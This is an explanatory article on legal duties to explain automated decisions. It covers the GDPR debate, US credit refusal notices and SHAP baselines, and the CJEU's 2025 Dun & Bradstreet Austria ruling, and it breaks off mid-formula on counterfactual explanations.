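# Requiring automated systems to explain each of their decisions, and the limits of such a requirement

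## What a duty to explain a decision asks for

Banks, employers and public agencies use automated systems to decide, or help decide, who gets a loan, a job interview or a benefit. Some laws require the organisation to tell a person why such a system decided against them. European law has had such a rule since 1995. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that the United States has no general right to an explanation. US credit law does, however, require lenders to give specific reasons for a refusal. Lawyers, philosophers and computer scientists have debated for a decade whether anyone can fulfil these duties when the system is complex, and what the affected person gains if they do.

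Much of the argument depends on what "explain" means. Suppose a bank refuses a loan to a woman earning £30,000 a year after a computer model scores her application. If she asks why, the bank could describe how its system works in general: the model calculates a score from income, debts and payment history, and the bank refuses anyone below a cut-off. It could tell her which facts about her counted, and how heavily. It could tell her what would have changed the result. *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) uses this example, in which she would have got the loan with an income of £45,000. Or the bank could defend the rule itself by saying why a lender should refuse people with her income and record. Each of these is an honest answer, and the bank can give any one of them without the others.

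The woman is the decision subject, the person an organisation makes a decision about. The bank is the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. The developer, which built the system, may be a different company.

In *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi (2017) distinguish explanations of "system functionality", meaning the general logic of a system and its expected consequences, from explanations of "specific decisions", meaning the reasons and individual circumstances behind one result. Much of the later debate takes up this distinction. The possible explanation also depends on timing. Before the bank has scored the woman, it can tell her what kinds of data the model considers and what a score is for, but it has no decision to explain yet. Afterwards it can also tell her what her score was, which of her data the model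 used and how much weight each item carried.

A decision-level explanation is an account of why a system made one decision about one person. System-level transparency is information about how a system works and performs across everyone it makes decisions about. It is broader than "system functionality" because it includes error rates and outcomes, which a description of the mechanism doesn't contain and someone has to measure. The operator or an outsider measures them in an audit, which examines the whole system's data, error rates and results.

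Selbst and Powles, in *Meaningful information and the right to explanation* (2017), think there is no real distinction between explaining a system and explaining its decisions. A trained model is generally deterministic, so the same inputs give the same output. Anyone with a complete description of the model and the woman's data could therefore work out her result, and a complete explanation of the system would already explain every decision it makes. That is right, but it depends on the explanation being complete. Selbst and Powles accept that trade secrecy may prevent disclosure of a whole model, and that a bare list of its inputs would let her do little more than check her file for mistakes. Explaining a decision also does not fully explain the system. Even from a full explanation of her refusal, she would not learn how often the system wrongly refuses other people.

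### What the explanation is for

In their paper on counterfactuals, Wachter and colleagues name three aims for the person subject to a decision: to understand why it was made, to have grounds to contest it, and to know what to change to get a better result later. To contest a decision is to challenge it as wrong and seek its reversal. Someone who raises her income to meet the rule and applies again has accepted the rule rather than contested the decision.

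Explanations may also serve people other than the applicant. A court or regulator may want them to detect error or discrimination. Brkan and Bonnet (2020), in *Legal and Technical Feasibility of the GDPR's Quest for Explanation*, count preventing discriminatory or otherwise unlawful decisions among the core legal reasons for explanations. Selbst and Barocas (2018), in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, add that respect for a person's dignity may require telling her why a decision was made, whether or not she can use the explanation. They take this reason seriously (people tolerate an unwelcome outcome better when they think they were treated properly in the process), but find it hard to administer because it gives little guidance about what kind of explanation is due or how much accuracy to give up for it.

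An explanation that serves one of these purposes can fail another. The sentence about £45,000 is useful to an applicant who can earn more. It also reveals the income on file, so she would notice if the bank had that figure wrong. But if the mistake is a missed payment that belongs to someone with the same name, the sentence may still be true and would not reveal the mistake. According to Selbst and Barocas, even the proposers of counterfactual explanations concede that a person who wants to contest a decision will probably need to understand its logic. Selbst and Barocas themselves object that advice of this kind takes the rules as given and teaches people to work within them.

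### Why a learned model resists explanation

Some automated decisions are easy to explain. Brkan and Bonnet describe a university that averages each candidate's school marks, ranks them by average and admits from the top. People wrote that procedure down in advance, and anyone who knows it and the marks can say exactly why a candidate was not admitted.

Developers make a learned model differently. They give a pattern-finding procedure a large set of past cases, such as old loans with a record of who repaid, and the procedure adjusts the numbers inside the model until its outputs fit the record well. No one writes down a reason for refusing a particular kind of applicant. The resulting model may be short and simple, or it may contain millions of interconnected variables.

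Selbst and Barocas list four properties that determine how hard a model is to follow. In a linear model, each extra £1,000 of income moves the score by the same amount. In a monotonic model, more income may help a little or a lot, but the direction never reverses. A continuous model has no sudden jumps, and a model of low dimension considers few variables. As a model loses these properties, people become unable to work out in their heads what it would do with a given applicant, and Selbst and Barocas then call it inscrutable. Publishing such a model would not help, because it would still be too large and intricate to follow.

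Interactions between inputs also make it hard to say how much each one contributed to a decision. Suppose a model refuses only applicants who have both a low income and a short time at their address, and the woman has both. If either fact were different, she would get the loan. One could attribute all of the refusal to her income, since a higher income would have prevented it, or half, since the two facts worked together. The model's arithmetic does not determine which answer is right, so anyone who wants a number has to adopt a convention for dividing the refusal between the inputs. Real models may combine hundreds of inputs in this way.

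A model's rules can also be easy to read but hard to make sense of. Selbst and Barocas quote the legal scholar Paul Ohm's forecast that marketers will choose which shoes to advertise to us by the fruit we eat at breakfast. Anyone can understand that rule, but nobody can say why it should hold. Goodman and Flaxman (2016), in *European Union regulations on algorithmic decision-making and a "right to explanation"*, trace this problem to the method, which looks for reliable correlations rather than causes. So a bank might disclose its full rule and still leave the person affected unable to judge whether it is fair. Selbst and Barocas argue that judging fairness requires looking at how the developers built the model, including the options they considered and rejected.

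### Two ways to produce reasons

Explainable AI is research that tries to make automated systems understandable to people. Brkan and Bonnet find no standard definition of it. Its practitioners have several aims besides satisfying the law, including repairing systems that fail and building more accurate ones. Two approaches matter for a duty to explain.

One way to explain a decision is to use an interpretable model, simple enough that a person can follow the actual calculation from input to decision. The other is to keep a black-box model, whose workings are secret or too complex for a person to follow, and add a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method computes after the decision. Many post-hoc methods produce a feature attribution, a number for how much each input contributed to the result; SHAP is the best known of these methods. Counterfactual explanations, which describe what would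 have had to be different for the decision to change, are also usually post-hoc.

An explanation is faithful if it reports what actually produced the decision, rather than a merely plausible reason. An interpretable model's explanation is faithful because it is the calculation itself, but the faithfulness of a post-hoc explanation is always in question. Tech Policy Press' *Understanding Right to Explanation and Automated Decisionmaking* notes that post-hoc methods only approximate how the model reaches its decisions, and do so less reliably as the model grows more complex. *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (2026) cites evidence that slightly different inputs can receive dramatically different explanations even when the prediction stays the same. Two applicants with nearly identical files might therefore both be refused but given quite different reasons. In *The Algorithmic Explainability 'Bait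 and Switch'*, Babic and Cohen (2023) call such post-hoc explainable AI "fool's gold" and recommend interpretable models where they suit the task, though they acknowledge that these will be less accurate in some settings.

Counterfactuals withstand this criticism better than attributions do. Anyone with access to the model can check a counterfactual, without understanding how the model works, by entering £45,000 in place of £30,000 and seeing whether the refusal turns into an offer. The weakness of counterfactuals is that several different changes might each have secured the loan, so somebody has to choose which to report, and in practice that will be the bank. Wachter and colleagues accept that the smallest change is not always the most helpful one.

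### The dispute over European law, 2016 to 2018

The modern argument began with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, which the European Parliament adopted in April 2016 and which took effect in May 2018. Goodman and Flaxman, writing for computer scientists, said that it would "effectively create" a right to an explanation of decisions made by algorithm. They thought an adequate explanation would, at a minimum, show how the model's inputs relate to its predictions, so that people could ask whether the model is less likely to recommend a loan for a minority applicant. Their legal argument was brief, but the press took up the claim.

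Wachter and colleagues replied in 2017 that the regulation contains no such right. The words "an explanation of the decision reached" appear only in Recital 71, part of the preamble, which guides interpretation but is not binding. Article 22, the binding article on automated decisions, gives people a right to human intervention, to express their view and to contest the decision, but not to an explanation. They took the omission to be deliberate, because the negotiators had not kept a binding right to explanation that the Parliament proposed in an earlier draft. Other articles require "meaningful information about the logic involved". Two of these apply when an organisation collects the data, before there is any decision to explain, and a third, on access to one's data, uses the same words. Wachter and colleagues concluded that people have only a limited "right to be informed" about how a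 system works in general.

Selbst and Powles replied later the same year that this was still a right to explanation under a weaker name. They also warned against reading much into the drafting history, since the negotiators had rejected many proposals. They argued that information is "meaningful" only if a person without technical training can use it, at the very least to tell whether she has a claim for discrimination.

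The two sides agreed more than their papers' titles suggest. Both accepted that the law requires some information about a system's logic, but they differed over how closely it must fit the individual case. The European Union's highest court has since ruled on the question, in a dispute over a refused phone contract in Vienna. The dispute over whether the right exists has ended, but *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) reports that many scholars still doubt its usefulness, partly because the GDPR's rule on automated decisions covers only those based "solely" on automated processing. It also credits the controversy with bringing different disciplines together over how to explain AI decisions.

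### Three charges against the duty

Critics of a duty to explain argue that deployers cannot meet it, that meeting it does not help, and that it focuses on the wrong thing.

The claim that deployers cannot meet the duty rests on the difference between plausible and faithful explanations. If the bank's model is a black box and post-hoc methods only approximate it, the bank can send the woman a letter giving reasons without anyone knowing whether they are the real ones. This may be legal, since *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* observes that explanation rights in data protection law typically do not require faithfulness. Defenders such as Selbst and Powles reply that if a technology cannot provide what the law requires, deployers may not lawfully use it.

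Even a faithful explanation may be of little use to the person who receives it. Edwards and Veale (2018), in *Enslaving the Algorithm*, observe that few ordinary people use their existing right to request their data, and that mainly journalists and insiders use it effectively. They fear a "transparency fallacy", in which a right that is hard to exercise creates the impression of a remedy, much as unread privacy policies create the impression of consent. Their earlier *Slave to the Algorithm* (2017) called the search for a right to explanation in the GDPR "at best distracting". *Beyond Explanation* (2026) objects that an applicant who is told her debts are too high for her income cannot verify that this was the reason, and *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) argues that explanation methods alone do not give people enough to exercise their right to contest.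 Defenders answer that people need explanations to speak up for themselves in an informed way, and that contesting a decision is a central part of doing so, an argument that *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) credits to the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh.

Some faults do not show in any single case. Goodman and Flaxman demonstrate this with simulated data in which white and non-white borrowers are equally likely to repay (95 per cent). A cautious lender approves an applicant only if the lower end of the model's confidence interval is above 90 per cent. Because the sample contains fewer non-white borrowers, the estimates for them are less certain, and when they make up less than 30 per cent of the population, the lender offers them no loans. An applicant who was told that the model's estimate for her was too uncertain would have a true explanation but would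 not know about the pattern, which appears only when someone compares approvals across the two groups. Edwards and Veale make the same point about bias in general and would put more effort into assessing systems before anyone uses them. Defenders of a duty to explain answer that a sound audit does not help an applicant whose file contains a mistake, a gap that *Beyond Explanation* also finds in existing audit laws.

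## Reasons for refused credit in the United States

Since the 1970s, long before the debate over explaining learned models, American lenders have had to tell people why they were refused credit. Congress passed the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in 1974 to stop lenders from discriminating by sex or marital status. In 1976 it added race, religion, age and other grounds, and began to require reasons for refusals. The details are in Regulation B, which the Federal Reserve wrote and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) took over in 2011, according to the CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026).

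Congress expected the duty to explain refusals to make lenders less inclined to discriminate. It also expected applicants who learned the reason to be able to improve their credit record or correct wrong information the lender had relied on. CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) documents both aims from court rulings and a Senate report. Wachter and colleagues named much the same benefits for applicants when they wrote about European law forty years after Congress acted.

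### What lenders must tell a refused applicant

The duty applies when a lender refuses an application, closes an account, worsens its terms or declines to raise a credit limit. A lender has 30 days from receiving a complete application to notify the applicant of its decision. If it refuses, it must give its reasons or tell her how to obtain them. The reasons must be specific and must be the main factors behind the decision. Regulation B does not allow a lender to say only that the applicant did not meet its internal standards or that her score was too low, which would be true of almost any refusal.

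CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the official commentary on the regulation, adds that reasons must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". It sets no fixed number of reasons but describes more than four as "not likely to be helpful", so four serves as a working maximum. When a scoring system makes the decision, the lender may name only factors that the system scored, and must include every one that was a principal reason. It must name the real factor, such as "age of automobile" in the commentary's example, even if the applicant will not see why it matters.

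A lender must give accurate reasons, but it does not have to say how or why a factor counted against the applicant. It may write "length of residence" even though "too short a period of residence" would be more helpful. An American bank could therefore send the woman with an income of £30,000 a notice with the single word "income". She would learn which fact counted, but not how heavily it counted or what income would have been enough (the kind of information a counterfactual explanation gives). The bank would not have to defend its rule either.

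Many lenders combine a score with a review by a staff member. The reasons given for a refusal must come from the stage the applicant failed. If her score fell in a grey band and a reviewer then refused her, the reasons must come from both stages. If a single fact, such as a bankruptcy, triggers an automatic refusal, the lender must name that fact.

Applicants may also receive a similar list under another federal law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act. A lender that used a credit score in refusing an applicant must disclose the score and up to four key factors that lowered it, or five if one is the number of recent enquiries about her credit. Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act* notes that the Act also covers some decisions about jobs and insurance. Listing the key factors does not satisfy the duty to give reasons for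 refusing credit. The factors explain the score, and a lender may refuse someone with a good score because her income is too low.

### Reasons from a points scorecard

Lenders have long used scorecards, which award points for each part of an applicant's record and compare the total with a pass mark. A scorecard is an interpretable model, but its calculation does not determine which reasons for a refusal are the principal ones.

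Suppose a lender requires 150 points for approval, and an applicant gets 55 for payment history, 30 for credit use (how much of her available credit she has drawn) and 50 for the age of her accounts. Her total is 135, and another 15 points from any of the three factors would have been enough. To say which factor caused the refusal, the lender needs a standard to compare each score with.

The commentary describes two methods of setting that standard. A lender can use the average points for each factor among "applicants whose total score was at or slightly above the minimum passing score", or the average among all applicants. Under either method, the lender names the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average.

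| | Payment history | Credit use | Account age | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant | 55 | 30 | 50 | 135 |
| Average of just-passing applicants | 65 | 55 | 32 | 152 |
| Applicant's shortfall against them | 10 | 25 | none (18 above) | 17 |
| Average of all applicants | 85 | 50 | 35 | 170 |
| Applicant's shortfall against them | 30 | 20 | none (15 above) | 35 |

The top reason for refusing the applicant is credit use when she is compared with applicants who just passed, and payment history when she is compared with all applicants. A notice with two reasons would include both factors under either method, but with only one reason, the method would determine which part of her file the notice pointed to. Account age is not a reason under either method because her accounts are older than average in both comparisons.

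The comparison with just-passing applicants is more useful if she wants to know how to qualify. Matching their average on credit use would raise her score by 25 points to 160, enough to pass, while matching their average on payment history would raise it only to 145. The comparison with all applicants shows where she differs most from the typical applicant, who in this example scores well above the pass mark. A lender may use either method, or any other that gives results "substantially similar" to one of them. Because the two methods can rank different factors first, lenders have considerable discretion over which reasons they give.

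### Shapley values and the choice of baseline

A lender that uses a learned model may have no fixed points to compare. In *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, Sudjianto and Burakov (2026) contrast such models with conventional scorecards. A conventional scorecard treats use of 85 per cent of available credit the same way in a clean fifteen-year record and in a two-year record with recent late payments. Gradient-boosted trees, a kind of learned model that adds up the results of many small decision trees, can treat it as more serious in one record than in the other, so the number of points an applicant loses for credit use depends on the rest of her file.

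SHAP, short for Shapley Additive Explanations, deals with this by borrowing a formula that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for dividing the proceeds of a joint effort among the participants. In its simplest form, the lender picks a baseline, which is another record to compare the applicant with. It then switches the inputs one at a time from the baseline's values to the applicant's and notes how far each switch moves the score. The size of a move may depend on which inputs have already switched, so the method averages over every possible order. The contribution φ of input i is

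φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The model has n inputs. S is any group of them that leaves out input i, and |S| is its size. The score v(S) is the model's output when the inputs in S have the applicant's values and the others have the baseline's. The second bracket is the change in the score when input i joins the group. The first bracket is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the members of S switch before i. The sum runs over every possible S. The contributions of all the inputs add up to the difference between the applicant's score and the baseline's.

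A lender might calculate an applicant's risk score as 10a + 10b + 20ab, where a higher score is worse. Here a is 1 if the applicant has a recent late payment and 0 otherwise, and b is 1 if her credit card is nearly at its limit and 0 otherwise. Each problem adds 10 points by itself, and having both adds a further 20, for a total of 40.

She is compared with someone who has neither problem and so scores 0. If the late payment switches first, it raises the score from 0 to 10, and the card then raises it to 40. If the card switches first, it adds 10 and the late payment adds 30. With two inputs, each order has a weight of one half, so the late payment gets ½ × 10 + ½ × 30 = 20. The card also gets 20.

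She can also be compared with someone who scores 10 and has a recent late payment but an unused card. Switching the late payment changes nothing, because both people have one, so it gets 0. Switching the card raises the score from 10 to 40, whichever factor is switched first, so the card gets 30.

Both calculations are exact and use the same applicant and the same model. The late payment is half of the explanation when the clean record is the baseline, but it disappears from the notice when the other record is used. Each result correctly accounts for the gap between two particular records. The formula does not specify which record to use as the baseline, so even a lender that calculates honestly has to choose one, and that choice can determine what the applicant reads.

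The scorecard already involved this choice. When a model only adds up points, the order of switching inputs does not matter, and the Shapley contributions are the differences in the table. When inputs interact, the lender also needs a convention for dividing their joint effect, and Shapley's formula divides it equally.

Sudjianto and Burakov show the effect of the baseline in a simulation built to resemble credit bureau data. Their applicant has a recent serious delinquency (a long-overdue payment) and uses 53 per cent of her available credit. They compare her with two groups of passing applicants, following the commentary's first method. Against a broad sample of people who only just passed, the delinquency contributes most to her worse score. Against passing applicants whose payment problems are more like hers, and who use 27 per cent of their credit on average, credit use contributes most.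 A lender that uses this method can therefore arrive at different top reasons, depending on which passing applicants it chooses for the comparison.

### A bank's procedure for choosing reasons

Researchers at Wells Fargo have proposed a way to write refusal notices with Shapley values, and the bank has applied for a patent on it. The method first groups related inputs into factors that an applicant would recognise, so that several measures of credit history become one factor. It then takes the difference between the applicant's score and that of an approved reference profile, and divides it among the factors. The notice names the factors with the largest shares. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, examine whether the method's design choices suit the purpose of a notice.

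The bank's researchers considered several reference profiles, including the nearest point to the applicant at which the model would approve. They used a favourable profile for their illustration, set at the 75th percentile of every input. Shanklin and colleagues argue for a reference close to the approval line. A notice is supposed to explain why the lender refused an applicant rather than approved her, so she needs to know where she fell short of qualifying. A comparison with an excellent borrower may not show her that. Their argument seems right about what helps the applicant, but it is less secure legally because the commentary also accepts a comparison with all applicants.

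They are more doubtful about dividing joint effects. In their example, a short credit history and high credit use together raise the model's estimate of risk by 4 units, but neither has any effect without the other. Delinquency adds 3 units and recent credit enquiries add 2.5, whatever else is in the file. The Shapley method splits the joint effect equally, giving 2 units each to short history and credit use, so a notice with two reasons lists delinquency and enquiries. But correcting the credit use figure alone would lower the estimate by 4 units, more than correcting either of the listed factors. If that figure were a clerical error, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

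Shanklin and colleagues show that ranking factors by how much the score would improve if each one changed alone can fail. Suppose the model imposes a penalty if either of two problems is present, and the applicant has both. Correcting one leaves the penalty in place, so this ranking would treat neither problem as contributing to it, even though together they caused it. They conclude that the purposes of the notice are a reason to reject the Shapley ranking in some cases but don't supply a rule to replace it. A longer notice would help in their example, since it could name all four factors, but the models now in use may have hundreds of inputs.

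### How well explanation tools find the reasons

*Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (Blattner, Stark and colleagues, 2023) reports what is probably the largest test of commercial explanation tools on lending models. In this joint project of the non-profit FinRegLab and researchers at Stanford University, seven technology companies ran their tools on the same credit models, and the researchers added several open-source tools. The models ranged from a logistic regression, a standard statistical method, to a neural network that used hundreds of items from credit reports. The researchers trained the models on 2009 to 2017 records from a representative sample of American consumers.

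Blattner and colleagues judged the tools on fidelity (whether a tool reliably finds the inputs that relate to a prediction), consistency (whether different tools find the same inputs) and usability (whether the information helps someone carry out a task, such as improving an applicant's chances of approval). Besides refusal notices, they tested whether the tools could help lenders look for discriminatory effects and manage the risk that a model stops working well. Some tools identified relevant information about the model for each of these uses. No tool did best at everything, and the researchers stress that much depends on how people design, set up and monitor a tool. The results suggest that people can explain complex credit models to some extent, but a lender cannot assume that a tool it buys will give accurate reasons.

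Preparing the data differently can change the explanation even when the lender keeps the same tool. *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (2025) examines routine steps such as replacing exact ages with ranges. In its example, SHAP ranks a 30-year-old's age as highly important when the data contain exact ages, probably because 30 is low for that data set. Grouping the ages into ranges such as "under 50" can make age look less important. An examiner checking SHAP values for signs of age discrimination might therefore miss them, whether the lender grouped the ages to hide something or just to tidy the data.

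Tests of which explanation is the most faithful can also conflict, so they may not settle such disagreements. Shanklin and colleagues compare three common tests and show that any two of them can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. One test keeps only the inputs that the explanation names and checks whether the model still reaches the same result. Another removes the named inputs and checks whether the result changes. For example, a notice might name just one of the two problems that can each trigger the penalty. It passes the first test, because that problem alone is enough to trigger the penalty, but fails the second, because the other problem keeps the penalty in place when the named one is removed.

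Shanklin and colleagues take this to mean that "faithful" is an incomplete instruction. Someone has to specify what the explanation claims about the model and which comparisons would confirm that claim, and these choices may differ between a refusal notice and a tool for correcting software. Once they are made, an explanation can clearly pass or fail. Much of the accuracy requirement still holds, because a lender that names a factor its model never used is wrong under any reading of "faithful".

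Even an accurate notice can mislead an applicant about risk. Late payments, credit enquiries and heavy credit use may all be signs of the same money trouble. Sudjianto and Burakov say that once a lender knows about the late payments and enquiries, credit use may add little to its estimate of whether the applicant will default, even though it still accounts for much of her bad score in the model. They propose a separate measure of how much each item adds to what the rest of the file already shows. For instance, if knowing her credit use raised the estimated chance of default from 10 to 20 per cent, it would multiply the odds by 2.25. They say this measure does not supply the reasons for a refusal, because the legal question is which factors the lender scored. A mathematical proof also addresses the limits of what SHAP values can reveal about a model.

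### The circulars on complex models and the rule of 2026

In 2022 the CFPB said that the duty to give reasons applies in full even when a model is so complex that the lender cannot identify the reasons for its decisions. The bureau wrote that lenders may not use a complex algorithm if it prevents them from giving specific and accurate reasons, and that failing to understand their own methods is no defence. Selbst and Powles had taken the same position on European law.

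In a note to its circular, the CFPB observed that lenders must be able to check the accuracy of post-hoc explanations, which are approximations, and that this may be impossible for less interpretable models. The warning is reasonable because software often has to estimate Shapley values, since calculating them by brute force for 30 inputs would mean scoring more than a billion combinations. But it does not address the problem in the two-input example, where the lender uses no approximation and the reasons still change with the baseline.

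A second circular, in 2023, covered the standard checklists from which lenders had for years picked reasons such as "insufficient income." The Financial Brand's *Banks* reports that the bureau warned lenders not to use these forms to misrepresent why they had refused someone, particularly when a model drew on data not usually found in a credit file. The bureau's director at the time, Rohit Chopra, said, "There is no special exemption for artificial intelligence." Under Regulation B's instructions for its sample forms, it was already not enough to tick the closest reason on the list if the real one was missing.

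The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, along with many other guidance documents. NCLC's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), an entry in the library of the National Consumer Law Center, a consumer advocacy group, records the withdrawal and refers to 67 withdrawn documents. Lenders' obligations did not change, because the circulars interpreted the Act and Regulation B, which both still require specific principal reasons, with no exception for complex models. The official commentary also still requires those reasons to be accurate. The withdrawal removed the regulator's public statement that a lender must give up a model it cannot explain. The argument for that conclusion is as good as before, but lenders can no longer be sure that the bureau would make it.

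The bureau then changed Regulation B itself. Its final rule of April 2026 leaves the section on reasons for refusals unchanged. The rule took effect on 21 July, according to Orrick's *CFPB finalizes amendments to Regulation B, eliminating disparate-impact liability provisions* (2026). It narrows the ban on discouraging people from applying, restricts lending programmes for disadvantaged groups and removes the "effects test", under which a lender could be liable for a neutral-looking policy that disproportionately harmed a protected group and had no legitimate justification, even without intent to discriminate. The amended commentary still prohibits lenders from deliberately using neutral criteria as stand-ins for a characteristic such as race.

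Refused applicants receive the same notice as before, but when the bureau removed the effects test, lenders lost a legal reason to compare outcomes between groups. Accurate notices would not show whether a rule excluded one group far more often than another, as in Goodman and Flaxman's simulation. The bureau has thus kept the duty to explain individual decisions but dropped a rule that held lenders responsible for the pattern across decisions. Mortgage lenders still have some legal reason to compare outcomes, because the Supreme Court has held that the Fair Housing Act allows claims based on discriminatory effects.

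States can require more than federal law does. *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026) reports that from 1 January 2027 Colorado will make banks show customers the data that an AI system used to refuse them. On 29 October 2026, the National Urban League and an association of community developers in Massachusetts sued the CFPB in federal court over all three of its amendments, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), a press release from the plaintiffs' lawyers at the National Consumer Law Center. The suit does not concern the duty to give reasons.

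## A refused phone contract in Vienna and the European right to an explanation

An American lender that refuses someone credit has to give its reasons or offer to give them. In the European Union, the person refused generally has to ask for an explanation. The leading case on what that explanation must contain involved a woman in Vienna who was refused a phone contract costing €10 a month. More than five years passed between the order that she be given an explanation and the ruling on what it had to include.

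### A good rating and a refusal

A mobile phone operator refused to sign or renew a contract with a customer, called CK in the court papers, because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria (D&B), a credit assessment company then trading as Bisnode. D&B later gave CK a score and told her that it had given equal weight to certain socio-demographic data about her. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), this information showed that her credit standing was very good, yet the operator had refused her on the grounds that she could not afford €10 a month. Vienna's administrative court thought it highly likely that what D&B had told her was untrue (Verwaltungsgericht Wien, 2022).

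CK had complained to Austria's data protection authority, which ordered D&B to give her meaningful information about the logic of the assessment. D&B appealed to the Federal Administrative Court, arguing that its algorithm was a trade secret. In October 2019 the court found that D&B had broken the GDPR, and gave it two weeks to provide the information or properly justify withholding it. The decision became final, but D&B provided nothing more. CK then turned to the City of Vienna, which enforces such orders. The city refused to act, saying that D&B had already told her enough.

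The Vienna court held that the city had no power to reopen that question. The court now had to write the enforcement order itself and attach a daily penalty. Austrian law requires such an order to leave no doubt about what the company must do, but the phrase "meaningful information about the logic involved" leaves much of that unclear.

### The provisions, and who owes the explanation

That phrase comes from three articles of the GDPR. Articles 13(2)(f) and 14(2)(g) require an organisation that obtains a person's data, whether from her or from another source, to tell her about any automated decision-making, its logic and its expected consequences for her. Article 15(1)(h) entitles her to the same information on request. Because she can make the request after a decision, Article 15(1)(h) is the provision best suited to getting that decision explained.

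Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a solely automated decision that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person has the right to obtain human intervention and to contest the decision.

CK faced a further difficulty because the operator had refused her the contract, while D&B had only sold it a score. The operator might not know how D&B had calculated the score, and if the score did not count as a decision, Article 22 might not apply to D&B, which could explain it. The CJEU suspended CK's case until it had decided another about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, which it did on 7 December 2023. Richard de la Tour (2024), the Advocate General who advised the judges in CK's case, summarises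 the SCHUFA ruling in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. By his account, a credit agency that calculates a person's probability of paying makes an automated decision if the business that receives the figure "draws strongly" on it in granting or refusing a contract. The rule may still not cover a person whose score is only one of several things that a member of staff considers.

In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal also had to decide how much human involvement takes a decision outside Article 22, in cases about drivers for the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. It found that Uber, which had blocked several drivers' accounts for alleged fraud, had not shown that its staff played more than a symbolic part in the process. It ordered both companies to tell drivers more about the automated decisions that affected them. Górski (2026) reports in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in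 Law* that one Amsterdam appeal ruling required only aggregate weights, meaning how heavily each factor counts across all cases, and that Austria's Federal Administrative Court took a similar position. A driver might learn from these weights that cancelled trips generally count for a lot, but not whether they were the reason he lost his account.

### What it would take to check the explanation

The Vienna court asked a university professor to determine what D&B had to disclose. He thought CK should receive the personal data that D&B had used, such as her date of birth, address and sex, and the value it had assigned to her for each factor. She should also receive the mathematical formula and the intervals within which different data receive the same value. For example, if everyone aged 30 to 39 gets the same number of points, she would need to know that age range. Anyone who put her values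 into the formula should get her actual rating.

This would not prove that D&B had used the formula, because it is easy to invent one that reproduces a single person's score. The expert also asked for a list of at least 100 other people whom D&B had scored with the same rule, if possible within six months before or after CK's assessment. D&B would document the calculation for all of them, or for at least 25 that the court picked, and explain every score that the formula did not reproduce. If doubts remained, an expert would get access to the system itself.

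The proposal offers a practical way to test whether an explanation is faithful. CK had asked about only one decision, but checking the answer means comparing it with decisions about other people, which amounts to a small audit. Those people had their own right to data protection, and D&B still claimed that its formula was secret. In February 2022 the Vienna court sent the CJEU a long list of questions about how to reconcile these claims.

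### The ruling of February 2025

On 27 February 2025, the CJEU held that under Article 15(1)(h) CK could require an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" in using her data to reach the result, in a concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible form. The judges reasoned that the provision is meant to let people give their view of an automated decision and contest it, which they cannot do effectively without understanding the reasons for it.

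The CJEU called this "a genuine right to an explanation" of both how the mechanism works and its result. The judges used the non-binding Recital 71, which was central to the 2017 dispute, to interpret the binding Article 15. Their reasoning was much like that of Selbst and Powles, who had found the right in the words "meaningful information".

The judges expected D&B to give a description from which the person could understand which of her data the company had used. The CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release that does not bind the Court, adds "and how they have been used", which is missing at that point from the English text of the judgment. The addition makes little difference, since a company can hardly explain the procedure it applied without saying what it did with the data. D&B could not meet the duty by handing over an algorithm or another complex formula, or by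 describing every step in detail, because neither would be concise and intelligible enough. Nor could it claim that the calculation was too complicated to explain.

The judges also suggested that, for credit profiling, the Vienna court could find it sufficient to tell CK how far different data would have changed the result. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), a commentary posted on a consumer law blog, presents this as part of what the company must explain, but in the judgment it is only something a national court might accept.

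The CJEU distinguished two possibilities regarding the contradictory rating. If D&B had withheld the profile it sent to the operator, CK could obtain that profile as part of her personal data. If the real profile differed from the one D&B had described to her, D&B also had to explain the difference.

The ruling gives CK less help in checking whether the new explanation is true, which is a real weakness because the case arose from an explanation that was probably false. The Vienna court had asked whether information is "meaningful" only if the recipient can tell that it matches the facts. The judges considered this together with the other questions on Article 15 and did not say that she must be able to check it herself. The words "actually applied" require a faithful explanation, so a plausible account of some other calculation would break the law. But CK would not be entitled to the expert's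 comparison cases. If she doubted the answer, she would depend on a court or on the data protection authority, which can demand any information it needs from the company.

### Two true answers to the same question

The judges suggested a counterfactual explanation for credit profiling, like telling the woman refused a loan that an income of £45,000 would have been enough. *The credit scoring company must not disclose its algorithm*, a comment by Geneva's centre for banking and financial law (CDBF) on the ruling, recommends the method and cites the paper by Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell.

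To find a counterfactual, a computer looks for an altered set of data x′ that makes the following sum as small as possible:

λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

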